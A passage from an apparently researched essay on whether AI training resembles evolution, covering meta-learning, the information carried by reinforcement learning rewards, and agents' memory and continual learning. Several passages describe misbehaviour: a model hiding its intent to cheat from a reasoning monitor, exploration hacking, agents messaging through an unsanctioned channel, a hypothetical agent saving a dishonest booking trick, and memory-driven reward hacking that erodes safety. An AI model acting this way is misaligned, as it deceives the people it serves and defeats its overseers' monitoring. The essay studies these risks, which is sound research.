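The outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on other pictures from the same task. It does this for a batch of tasks and adjusts θ so that the next round of adaptation will work better:

θ(new) = θ − η · ∂/∂θ Σ L(θ′)

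The program discards θ′ after each task and keeps only the improved starting point, θ. That does resemble evolution, with θ as the genome and θ′ as what one animal learned before it died.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested how much the inner loop contributed. They trained networks with MAML and then let the inner loop change only the last layer, which assigns the categories. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per category, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The outer loop had already found visual features that worked for new tasks, so the inner loop had little left to change.

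They also trained networks whose inner loop updated only the last layer from the start, a method they called ANIL ("almost no inner loop").

| Task | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, 5 categories, 1 example each | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Objects, 5 categories, 5 examples each | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Handwritten characters, 20 categories, 1 example each | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| Handwritten characters, 20 categories, 5 examples each | 96.4% | 98.0% |

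According to Pope, MAML spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer loop, and this work showed that researchers could remove almost all of the inner loop, or even the whole of it, for about the same performance. The results support him a little less strongly. ANIL made each training step 1.7 times as fast, cutting the time per step by about 40%. Raghu and colleagues removed the inner loop completely only after training had finished. Networks that learned many tasks together, without treating each one separately, ended up with features worse than random ones. Some task-by-task learning was therefore important during training, even though most of the inner loop was unnecessary.

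Later work found a case where a larger inner loop helps. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes results for BOIL, a method that reverses ANIL by letting the inner loop change everything except the last layer. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different dataset than the training tasks. Reusing old features may work well mainly when new problems resemble old ones, but the sharp left turn concerns problems that are unlike the old ones.

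Pope has described a closer parallel to evolution. An outer program would search automatically for a reward function F, judging each candidate by how well the AIs trained on it scored on a separate measure C. The program might select an F that rewards things that were only correlated with C in the training environment. If developers then used F to train new AIs in a different environment, those AIs could score well on F but badly on C, much as people can satisfy their drives but have low genetic fitness.

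Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly reproduced evolution's setup in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). Their outer loop designed the rule by which a population of agents learned to play Atari games, including the agents' learning targets. The resulting rule outperformed human-designed rules. Nested training is therefore more useful than Pope expected in 2023, but DeepMind's outer loop kept correcting the rule while the agents were still learning, rather than waiting for a billion steps.

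### One update of reinforcement learning

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the obvious parallel between the inner and outer loops of evolution and those of reinforcement learning with neural networks. Whether the parallel includes a large feedback gap depends on how much the inner loop does between updates, and published training recipes give some idea of that.

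DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the settings given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each update used 512 rollouts, made up of 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout. The company called its method R1-Zero because it applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training the model on worked examples. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

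The training program compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If r is an attempt's reward, m is the average for the group and s is the group's standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

A = (r − m) / s

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, including reasoning tokens that had nothing to do with the result. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

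Suppose also that rollouts average 10,000 tokens. This is reasonable, since the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 per problem on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model then writes 512 × 10,000, or about 5.1 million, tokens for each update.

The reward contains very little information by comparison. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analysed the problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If the model succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded gives

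H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. It is 0.81 bits when the model succeeds a quarter of the time and only 0.08 when it succeeds 99% of the time, because success is then hardly news.

For pretraining, Ord starts from the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Knowing how common each token is brings this down to about 11 bits. For most of training, the model can partly predict the next token from context, so he estimates that each token adds about 3 bits of new information. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, which he takes to be about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by about 10¹³ tokens of training text and again gets about 3 bits per token.

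| | Pretraining | Rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Rollouts of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 512 million |
| Most information available | About 15 million bits | 512 bits | 512 bits |
| Tokens per bit | About 0.3 | 10,000 | 1 million |

The last column uses Ord's guess that OpenAI's o3 outputs a million tokens on software and research tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The reward for using tags adds at most one more bit per rollout, and almost nothing once the model always uses them.

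Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. The bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a proof is correct may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The 512 bits limit how precisely the developers' wishes can guide the change in the weights, but not how much the weights can change, since the update also depends on 5 million tokens that the model wrote.

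Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more than pretraining does, because reinforcement learning and selection both act on the outcome of a long stretch of behaviour without identifying which part was good. In R1-Zero, the reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages. The rewards did nothing to prevent this, since a correct answer earned the same reward however the reasoning was written. But people could see the problem in the text and did not need several generations to respond, as selection does. DeepSeek dealt with it in R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on examples.

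A more detailed reward lets fewer things go unnoticed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes how to train models to plan trips. A model can make up to 60 tool calls, such as searches, within a limit of 30,000 tokens before its plan gets a score. A second model converts the plan into a standard form, and a program checks it for common sense and firm requirements. If there were ten yes-or-no checks and the score were the number passed, the score would have 11 possible values and carry at most about 3.5 bits. That is more than the one bit a pass-or-fail score can carry, but still little information about up to 60 actions.

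### Long reasoning as an inner loop

After long chains of thought became common, a commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this should revive the comparison with evolution. The commenter wrote that "extremely long chains-of-thought on hard problems" seemed to more or less meet Pope's three conditions: the reasoning is an inner process that works towards a solution, it runs for thousands of steps between updates, and nobody intervenes while it runs.

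A reader whom the essay had persuaded to stop using the usual evolution analogies replied that training differs from evolution in two ways. Training can update the model on the contents of its reasoning, while evolution cannot write what an animal saw or thought into its offspring's genes. The model also does not return to a blank state after each chain of thought, so it keeps the representations of human values it already had. The reader admitted not having worked through the analogy, and wasn't sure whether a "lifetime" should mean one chain of thought or all the chains in a training run.

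Unlike evolution, training can act on the contents of a model's reasoning, and it can do so in two ways. Ordinary training of this kind judges an attempt only by its result, but the update then adjusts the probability of each token in the reasoning. It is as though parents who had many children could pass on the particular thoughts that led them to have those children. Developers can also score the reasoning itself and penalise a plan to cheat even when the cheating works.

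The second form can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With strong enough pressure, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer mentioned it. The reply also called training on the chain of thought a bad idea, and predicted that developers would move away from readable reasoning altogether. In Meta's Coconut method, for instance, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of words. Gradient descent can still train such a system, but a person cannot read its reasoning.

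Starting from a trained model is less reassuring than the reply suggests. A model that represents human values can predict what people would approve of without acting on those values, just as a con artist can understand what other people value. Still, pretraining on human writing gives reinforcement learning a very different starting point from the newborn brain in Pope's account, and many rollouts will already follow familiar human approaches to a problem.

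Pope would probably reject the comparison at an earlier step. By an inner optimiser he means a learning rule like the brain's, so a chain of thought, which changes no weights, does not count as one. On that definition, reinforcement learning does not exactly repeat the human mechanism. But the definition leaves open how far behaviour can drift before training corrects it, since reasoning can change what a model does next without changing its weights. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a test on its third attempt can exploit it for the rest of the rollout.

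### How reinforcement learning scores on the four tests

| Test | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The loss scores every prediction | The reasoning has no separate training signal, but the reward can omit things developers want |
| Power | One token before the next score | About 10,000 tokens, and perhaps a million on long tasks |
| Supervision | Dense, and used at the next update | Prompt but sparse, often one verdict per rollout |
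| Persistence | Through weight updates | Through weight updates |

Reinforcement learning lacks the persistence that human culture had. In DeepSeek's recipe, the model generates each of the 512 attempts without access to the others. Once the program has used them for an update, it can delete the text, so later attempts benefit only from what changed in the weights. Humans could pass on what they learned without genetic selection, but attempts in ordinary reinforcement learning can build on earlier ones only through the outer loop. A notebook shared between attempts would let them build on earlier work directly.

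For the same reason, the figure of 5 million tokens per update greatly overstates the inner loop's power. Those tokens come from 512 separate rollouts, each about 10,000 tokens long. If each token counts as one step, a rollout has about 120,000 times fewer steps than Pope's estimate of 1.2 billion for a human generation. With rollouts of a million tokens, the difference would be about 1,200 times. A token and a brain update are hardly equivalent, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but the difference does shrink as rollouts get longer.

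The loops can also be compared by how much computation they use. By a common rule of thumb, producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. Generating the rollouts would then take a quarter of the total computation. Very long contexts and discarded attempts raise that share, but the imbalance is still far smaller than the billionfold one in Pope's second condition.

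Supervision is harder to judge. Pope says developers can choose any ratio of supervision to activity and intervene whenever they want. In DeepSeek's recipe, the delay between generating attempts and training on them was short compared with a human generation. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and divided them among 16 updates, so the last update used attempts generated by weights that were 15 updates out of date.

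However, an outer loop can correct only behaviour that occurs during training. If a bad behaviour appears in one attempt in 100, a batch of 512 will almost certainly include it. If it appears in one attempt in 10,000, only about one batch in 20 will, and even then the reward may not penalise it. One of Pope's critics raised the possibility of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that the reward cannot reinforce or discourage them. More frequent updates would not solve this. But the model would have to understand its training and aim to resist it, which is a different problem from the slow correction that let culture outrun selection.

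The objective test also gives a mixed result. Unlike a brain, a chain of thought has no reward system of its own that pulls it away from what the outer loop selects for. But developers can easily choose a reward that leaves out something they care about, as DeepSeek did with readability. Pope's parallel with F and C applies in a milder form, in which people choose F and check the results against C themselves.

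Ord suspects that the sparse signal also makes reinforcement learning narrower than pretraining. He recalls that a DeepMind agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't beat a child at noughts and crosses. If he is right, reinforcement learning is less likely to produce the sudden spread of ability across many domains that a sharp left turn requires. But it can also produce general habits. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its answers and format, yet the model began to reconsider its work and explore alternative approaches, which are useful for many kinds of problem.

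Pope thought developers had no reason to let an inner loop run far ahead of the outer one, because it would waste computation. That argument has since become weaker. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared OpenAI's reasoning models and estimated that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives the same gain as 100 times as much computation when the model answers. A developer who believed this would often choose longer reasoning over more training, which would mean more inner-loop activity for each correction by the outer loop.

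Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve by reasoning long enough. But Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. More training can also let a model solve tasks that it could not have solved with any amount of extra reasoning. A commenter on Ord's work noted that if reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computation at every stage, its progress would start later but would not be any slower on a logarithmic scale. Returns worsen only if each unit of computation yields less and less information.

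Longer tasks could have that effect. If a model worked on a project for a month and then received a single pass or fail, its developers would have one bit of feedback for correcting a month of decisions. They could score the work every day instead, but they would need to know what good progress looks like after only a few days.

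## Learning between weight updates: context, memory and tools

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's weights store what it learns from an attempt, so the training program can discard the text of the attempt. Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed until the company releases a new version, so anything it learns after that has to be in text that it can read. This learning can accumulate as human culture did only if some of the text outlasts the session that produced it.

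### How a model learns from its context

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network with fixed weights transforms the result. Suppose a user writes that "dax" means "twice" and then types "clap dax". At the second "dax", attention mixes in information from the definition. This changes the vector that enters the small network and makes the model more likely to answer "clap clap", although no weight has changed.

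Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that context affects a block in the same way as a temporary change to its weights. Let a be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the context, and a + d the vector it produces with the context. The small network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, so the context changes the result from Wa to W(a + d). Leaving the context out and adding the following matrix to W gives the same result:

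ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because ΔW times a is exactly Wd. With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W is 3, a is 2 and the context adds 0.5 to a. The result is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. Without the context, a weight of 3.75 would give the same result, since 3.75 × 2 = 7.5.

ΔW is a very restricted change. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but one column and one row of 1,000 numbers each are enough to specify ΔW. The change is also temporary, and the stored weights stay the same. ΔW depends on a, which depends on the current token, so the next token needs a different ΔW.

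Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a small transformer (the usual design for language models) they had trained to infer linear functions from examples. Its errors were almost identical with the examples in its context and with the adjusted weights but no examples. They also showed that reading examples one at a time resembles a series of gradient descent steps, which shrink as each new example adds less.

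The equivalence follows from algebra, so it holds whether or not the model has learned anything useful. Researchers have disagreed about whether in-context learning is really learning. In one experiment that Dherin and colleagues discuss, giving the examples random labels barely reduced performance, which suggests that the examples mostly drew on what the model had already learned. In a later experiment, small models behaved the same way, but large ones began to learn from the altered labels.

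### When the session ends

The program running the model discards the vectors at the end of a session. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, the model therefore begins the next conversation with no memory of the last. Kulveit noted in 2023 that this put GPT-4 in much the same position as an animal without culture.

Companies have since given their models ways to keep notes. ChatGPT and Claude already write and store memories, according to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how AI could learn on the job without a theoretical breakthrough. For software projects, the essay's author keeps a short file that every new Claude agent receives when it starts. The file points to longer documentation that the agent can search when needed.

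Early versions worked badly. ChatGPT saved irrelevant memories, and models brought up their notes where they didn't belong. The essay attributes this to the difficulty of writing a useful note. A model has to work out what it learned in the current session and guess how a fresh copy of itself will react to the note.

### How a lesson survives

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, a model that can operate software, to book deliveries. At 4:30 pm on Monday, the booking site rejects an order with the message "invalid postcode". The agent checks the postcode, tries several formats and eventually finds a page explaining that bookings close at 4 pm. So far, what it has learned is only in its context. Before the session ends, the agent adds a line to its memory file: "After 4 pm, 'invalid postcode' means bookings have closed. Try again after 8 am." It loses everything else it worked out when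 the session ends.

On Thursday a new session begins with the same weights, and the program running the agent puts the memory file at the start of the context. When the error appears, attention brings in the note just as it brought in the definition of "dax", and the agent waits until morning. It starts from where Monday's session stopped, without having discovered anything itself.

Lessons can persist in other forms too. The agent could add a written procedure for late orders to a skill library, a collection of procedures for later sessions to consult. It could write a short script that holds late orders until eight, which other copies could run without any record of the reason for the delay. It could also message other agents. Operators do not always control these channels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages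 and files through an unsanctioned channel during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Suppose instead that on Monday the agent had found that the site accepts late orders if the sender marks them as urgent medical supplies. The trick gets furniture delivered on time, so an agent that saves whatever works would save it.

| Test | Sessions without memory | Sessions that share memory |
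|---|---|---|
| Objective | The agent tries to complete the task | Notes survive if they seem to help complete tasks |
| Power | One session's work | All the work since someone last corrected the notes |
| Supervision | The user, during the session, and the developer, at the next weight update | The same, plus anyone who reads and edits the notes |
| Persistence | None | For as long as the notes last, even under a new model |

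The medical trick does badly on the objective test because the notes preserve successful bookings, not honest ones. It also persists, and each session that uses it can add to it, perhaps by inventing a hospital to go with the order. The developer never penalised the trick during training because the trick didn't exist yet.

The agent differs most from early humans in how it is supervised. Natural selection could not remove a single bad idea from a village, but a manager who opens the agent's memory file can delete a bad line in a minute, and later sessions will no longer read it. This depends on someone reading the file, and a manager is more likely to notice one odd sentence in a short list of notes than one odd condition among 300 scripts.

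### Whether agents get better with experience

Jonathan Cook and colleagues showed in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) that artificial agents can accumulate culture in simple simulated worlds. Each generation could learn from the previous one but also had to explore for itself. After several generations, the agents outperformed others that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This happened both when agents learned in context and when they learned through weight updates. But the researchers designed the training to encourage a balance between copying and exploring, a balance that a company's booking agent may not have.

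*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents built on current language models on a series of related problems. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading names and inconsistent formats, such as some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores more for using fewer, so remembering how the database works helps its score. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, which makes part of the agent's knowledge obsolete.

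A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system on the same problems with no access to its earlier experience. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of a possible 60 points. These are some of the averages across six kinds of task.

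| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in its context | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses a long history | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in its context | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which stores and retrieves separate memories | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice | 8.6% |
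| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history in its context | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is broadly right, although GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0 as with the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are also wide, up to 9 percentage points either way.

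An agent that keeps its full history is like a long-lived animal with an excellent memory, while one that relies on notes is closer to a culture, because it keeps only what someone thought worth writing down. On these results, agents usually learn better with their full history. But sessions have to end, and an agent starting a new one can't read everything that happened in earlier ones. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was also the best system at carrying useful lessons over when conditions changed, though it was slower to pick up what was new.

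The agents were often bad at recognising which of their beliefs to keep. They held on to early mistakes about the database even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. In a task about disease studies, misleading correlations seem to have distracted them. No system found the underlying pattern, although experts had judged it learnable.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of learning, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, change only text. The model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved performance on finance by almost 40%, but the model lost nearly all of that gain once it moved on to biology. The only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects was a form of self-distillation,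 which updates the weights while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version.

The text-based methods had similar trouble with a noisier task, predicting from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. ACE fitted past years better but could not predict later ones, and GEPA's instructions filled with generic advice about financial analysis. As with the lucky hat, a method that keeps whatever seemed to work will also keep coincidences.

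Changing the weights also had drawbacks. When some facts in Wikipedia changed and others stayed the same, the score of the model trained with self-distillation on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the new facts best, and its score on the unchanged facts fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26.

The clearest case of useful accumulation in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes from chains of steps in a webmail program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email, where each step depended on the one before. A playbook of advice from earlier attempts raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The playbook helped at every chain length, but hardly any system completed chains of ten steps. The researchers caution that the methods might rank differently with larger models or models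 that reason before they answer.

The evidence on skill libraries is similarly mixed. *DRIVE* (2026) reports that web agents succeeded more often, with some dips, as the number of recorded attempts used to build their library grew from 42 to 251. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), agents with a growing library scored higher on average in all four kinds of computer work tested. However, the researchers ran each comparison only once, and in one of the four the agent was already well ahead while its library was still empty.

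*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) finds that self-improvement brings modest gains that depend on the method, and that a broad skill library can make it harder for agents to adapt, because they spread their practice over skills that may be irrelevant. Human culture has a comparable problem, since each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People responded with schools, specialisation and indexes. Agents might do the same, but the experiments so far show them improving within settings that researchers chose, over tens or hundreds of attempts. None shows the open-ended growth that Morgan and Feldman think distinguishes human culture.

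### Drift in safety

An agent has to rely on its notes to build on them, but if it relies on them too much, it will repeat bad lessons along with good ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm this can do by having a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it found. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context, keeping the weights the same. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

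Notes can have this effect without recommending anything harmful. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on past experience without reflecting on it. A context full of advice on finishing coding tasks may also lead a model to treat the next request as another task to finish.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models memories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings that work had received. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memories, but with them, leading models chose what had earned high ratings over what the person needed in more than 60% of cases. In one example, an agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the experiment shows what a biased memory can do, but not how often one would form.

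They therefore also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and checked its safety every ten rounds. Its safety barely changed until round 60, when it collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. When Shao and colleagues studied models that retrained their own weights, safety declined gradually. An abrupt decline is harder to catch because earlier checks give no warning.

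Tools that agents save from one task can create risks in the next. In one test, agents first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive of files, and could save a tool for it. They then did a similar but risky task, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the system. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. This figure alone doesn't show how much of the danger came from reusing tools, since the same models might have written equally unsafe code from scratch.

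Simple warnings helped somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with ratings, a similar instruction reduced unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Later work has made more careful measurements. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether agents become less safe by accumulating ordinary memories, without anyone trying to corrupt them. In a stream of emails, unsafe behaviour rose over time in agents with memory, but it also rose in agents without memory, because the emails themselves had changed. Studying only the agents with memory would have led to the mistaken conclusion that memory caused the rise. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) uses a benchmark to test whether a skill saved from an earlier success is unsafe when reused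 on a later task.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three kinds of drift. Semantic drift changes what a note means, often through repeated summarising. "The customer slightly prefers mornings" might become "wants mornings" and then "mornings only". In procedural drift, an agent settles into a poor method, such as a convoluted workaround that keeps it from finding a simpler one. In goal drift, an agent gradually moves away from its original instructions. The refund habit fits goal drift, although it appeared quite suddenly.

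None of these experiments required a change in what the model had learned in training, just as contraception required no change in people's drives. The coding agent could still refuse, and did so when its notes were absent. Deleting the notes should therefore undo most drift of this kind, but it would also remove any useful lessons in them.

### Notes in place of learning

Agents can clearly store facts and procedures, but it is much less clear whether they can build new understanding this way and so keep improving far beyond what training gave them. Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a model with fixed weights cannot. By analogy, he says, no set of notes given to a 15-year-old could replace the 20 years of learning needed to become an expert.

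In his more technical argument, Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict the moves of a game-playing network while that network improves over a million rounds. The transformer's weights are then fixed. To continue the improvement, it would have to reproduce within its activations what the other network achieved through millions of weight changes. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he expects that a real transformer would copy the moves it had seen and then stop improving.

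Byrnes also proposes an experiment in which a model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context and tested on hard problems that the books do not cover. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because each idea in the subject rests on others. A student has to understand matrices before eigenvectors make sense, and her brain changes over several months as she learns. The model, by contrast, has to interpret the textbooks again for every token it writes, using only a fixed number of layers.

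The main objection is that the model can write down what it has worked out. Its final layers might produce a clear explanation of matrices, which its first layers could then take as input for the next step. Training could also reward models for writing explanations that work especially well for them. Byrnes replies that textbooks already contain clear explanations, and that adding the model's own notes only makes the textbook longer. This seems to me to overlook that notes aimed at a reader's particular confusion often help where a textbook doesn't. But nobody had run the experiment when he wrote, and the benchmarks above test whether agents can learn how a particular database or web program behaves, which requires few new concepts.

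*Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information from becoming more intelligent, and claims only that notes can supply the information. Real gains in intelligence, it argues, come with the next model. Byrnes and the essay therefore disagree less than they seem to. A freight company's agent can probably learn almost everything it needs from notes, while a group of agents trying to found a new science might not. They still disagree about how much important work is like the freight company's.

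The essay also suggests training models to keep better notes. After a task, the model would write notes, and fresh copies would use them on further tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The author guesses that about 89% of the further tasks should be similar to the first and 10% quite different, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes.

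Such training would give the outer loop control over note-taking, whereas natural selection had only crude control over human teaching. It could penalise the medical trick if the reward took account of honesty. But the author warns that it might push models towards notes too dense to read easily. That would weaken the easiest form of supervision, which is for a person to open the file and read it.

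In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025), Byrnes identified autonomous learning as the transition that matters most. He thought that an AI with all three of his ingredients of progress could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge, but that publicly available models did not yet have them to any significant degree. He thought the models were weakest at accumulating the results of selection, as scientists do when they correct their textbooks. They could do something similar only within a single context or when developers retrained them. He acknowledged that unreleased models might already be further along.

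Byrnes quotes Pope's simpler condition for autonomous learning, that a system must be better at judging its outputs than at producing them. It can then generate many attempts, keep the good ones and learn from those. Byrnes thinks this leaves out how discernment improves with practice.

Memory files have removed one obstacle that Byrnes described, because an agent can now delete a bad idea and pass the corrected notes to its successors. The 2026 results suggest that agents don't yet do this well. Agents kept outdated beliefs about the database, and the text-based methods lost old lessons while learning new ones. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The tests from June and July did not support his prediction, though they covered only public methods, and Asawa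 and colleagues tested none that update the weights during use.

Success in mathematics is harder to interpret. Some systems find new proofs and use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, to reject mistakes. Byrnes does not count this as discernment, because the judgement comes from the proof assistant, and law, business strategy and moral philosophy have no comparable checker. But a system can accumulate a lot of knowledge in fields that have a reliable external checker, so autonomous learning may well begin field by field.

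### Notes and new releases

An agent's feedback gap depends on how fast its notes build up and how long they go unchecked. *Prosaic Continual Learning* uses invented figures to show how much room there is. A model has a context of one million tokens and needs half of it for the task in hand, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it can continue for

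500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

In the essay's scenario, the company will have released a better model by then, which inherits the memories and compresses them. An interval of about 50 days is realistic, since two of the Claude models that Asawa and colleagues tested came out in February and April 2026.

In those 50 days, the agent would complete 500 tasks. If each used 500,000 tokens, it would process 250 million tokens and keep one in 500 as memories. Pope assumed that human culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn. A token of text is not equivalent to a brain update, but the tokens processed by just one agent between releases would number about a fifth of his 1.2 billion updates per human generation. A typical reinforcement learning attempt has far fewer tokens, around 10,000.

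A thousand copies would process 1,000 times as much, but at this rate their shared memories would fill the available space in 72 minutes. They would have to discard nearly everything or move it into documentation, where later copies could find it only by searching. For a large group of agents, how well they select what to keep therefore matters much more than how much experience they gather.

A new release does not necessarily correct the accumulated notes. In the essay's scheme, the new model reads the old model's memories, much as children with slightly different genes inherit their parents' culture. A better model might notice that the medical trick is dishonest and delete it, or it might rewrite the trick more concisely and apply it more skilfully.

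Harmful drift can also appear long before the next release. The customer-service agent's safety collapsed at round 60. At ten tasks a day, that would be the end of the sixth day, more than six weeks before a new model arrived. The useful gains in Asawa's tests also appeared within tens of problems, and in one sales task by the third problem. When behaviour can change this quickly, how often someone checks the notes matters more than the interval between releases.

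Deleting a note removes a lesson only if the lesson exists solely as text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to move lessons into the weights. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. Training adjusts the weights to make the student's answers more like the teacher's, so that the model no longer needs the demonstration. If a company used an agent's own notes in place of the demonstration, both the honest lesson about closing times and the medical trick could become permanent skills. Deleting the trick from the memory file would then not remove it from the model.

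## AI-made training data and AI-driven research

When a company trains a model on an agent's notes, one AI system's output becomes training data for another. In 2023, Pope described this as one of two ways AI progress might still become very fast. AIs could gather or refine the data their successors learn from, or they could take over the research that improves AI. He said either could be a fast takeoff but would not be a sharp left turn, because he expected alignment techniques to keep working. He thought the data route was riskier and more like human culture than the research route.

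### Selecting a model's best work

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes the data route as a loop:

1. Train a model on a body of data, so that its outputs roughly match the range of quality in that data.
2. Draw many outputs from the model and have a judge score them. The judge can be a person, another model, or a program that runs the output and checks the result.
3. Keep the outputs that score well and train the next model on them.
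4. Repeat, perhaps with a better judge built from the new model.

Suppose a model answers hard physics questions correctly 20% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the new training data is correct. If the next model reproduces that mixture and the judge filters its answers too, 95% of the answers it keeps are correct. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the two pass rates, which here is nine.

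Real judges have blind spots, though. Suppose one of the original 100 answers is wrong in a way the judge always favors, such as a confident derivation with a subtle sign error. The judge treats the other 99 as before.

| Rounds of selection | Correct | Wrong but persuasive | Plainly wrong | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 27% |
| 1 | 67% | 4% | 29% | 67% |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | Under 1% | 90% |
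| 10 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 93% |
| 30 | 46% | 54% | 0% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks in the third round and then falls, but the pass rate keeps rising, so developers who watched only the judge's scores would think they were making steady progress. The numbers are invented, and a sensible developer would change the judge long before the thirtieth round. But Pope expects that in most fields the scores will eventually stop tracking real quality and the loop will stop helping. Chess and mathematical proof are exceptions because they have reliable checkers, which scientific theories and military strategies lack.

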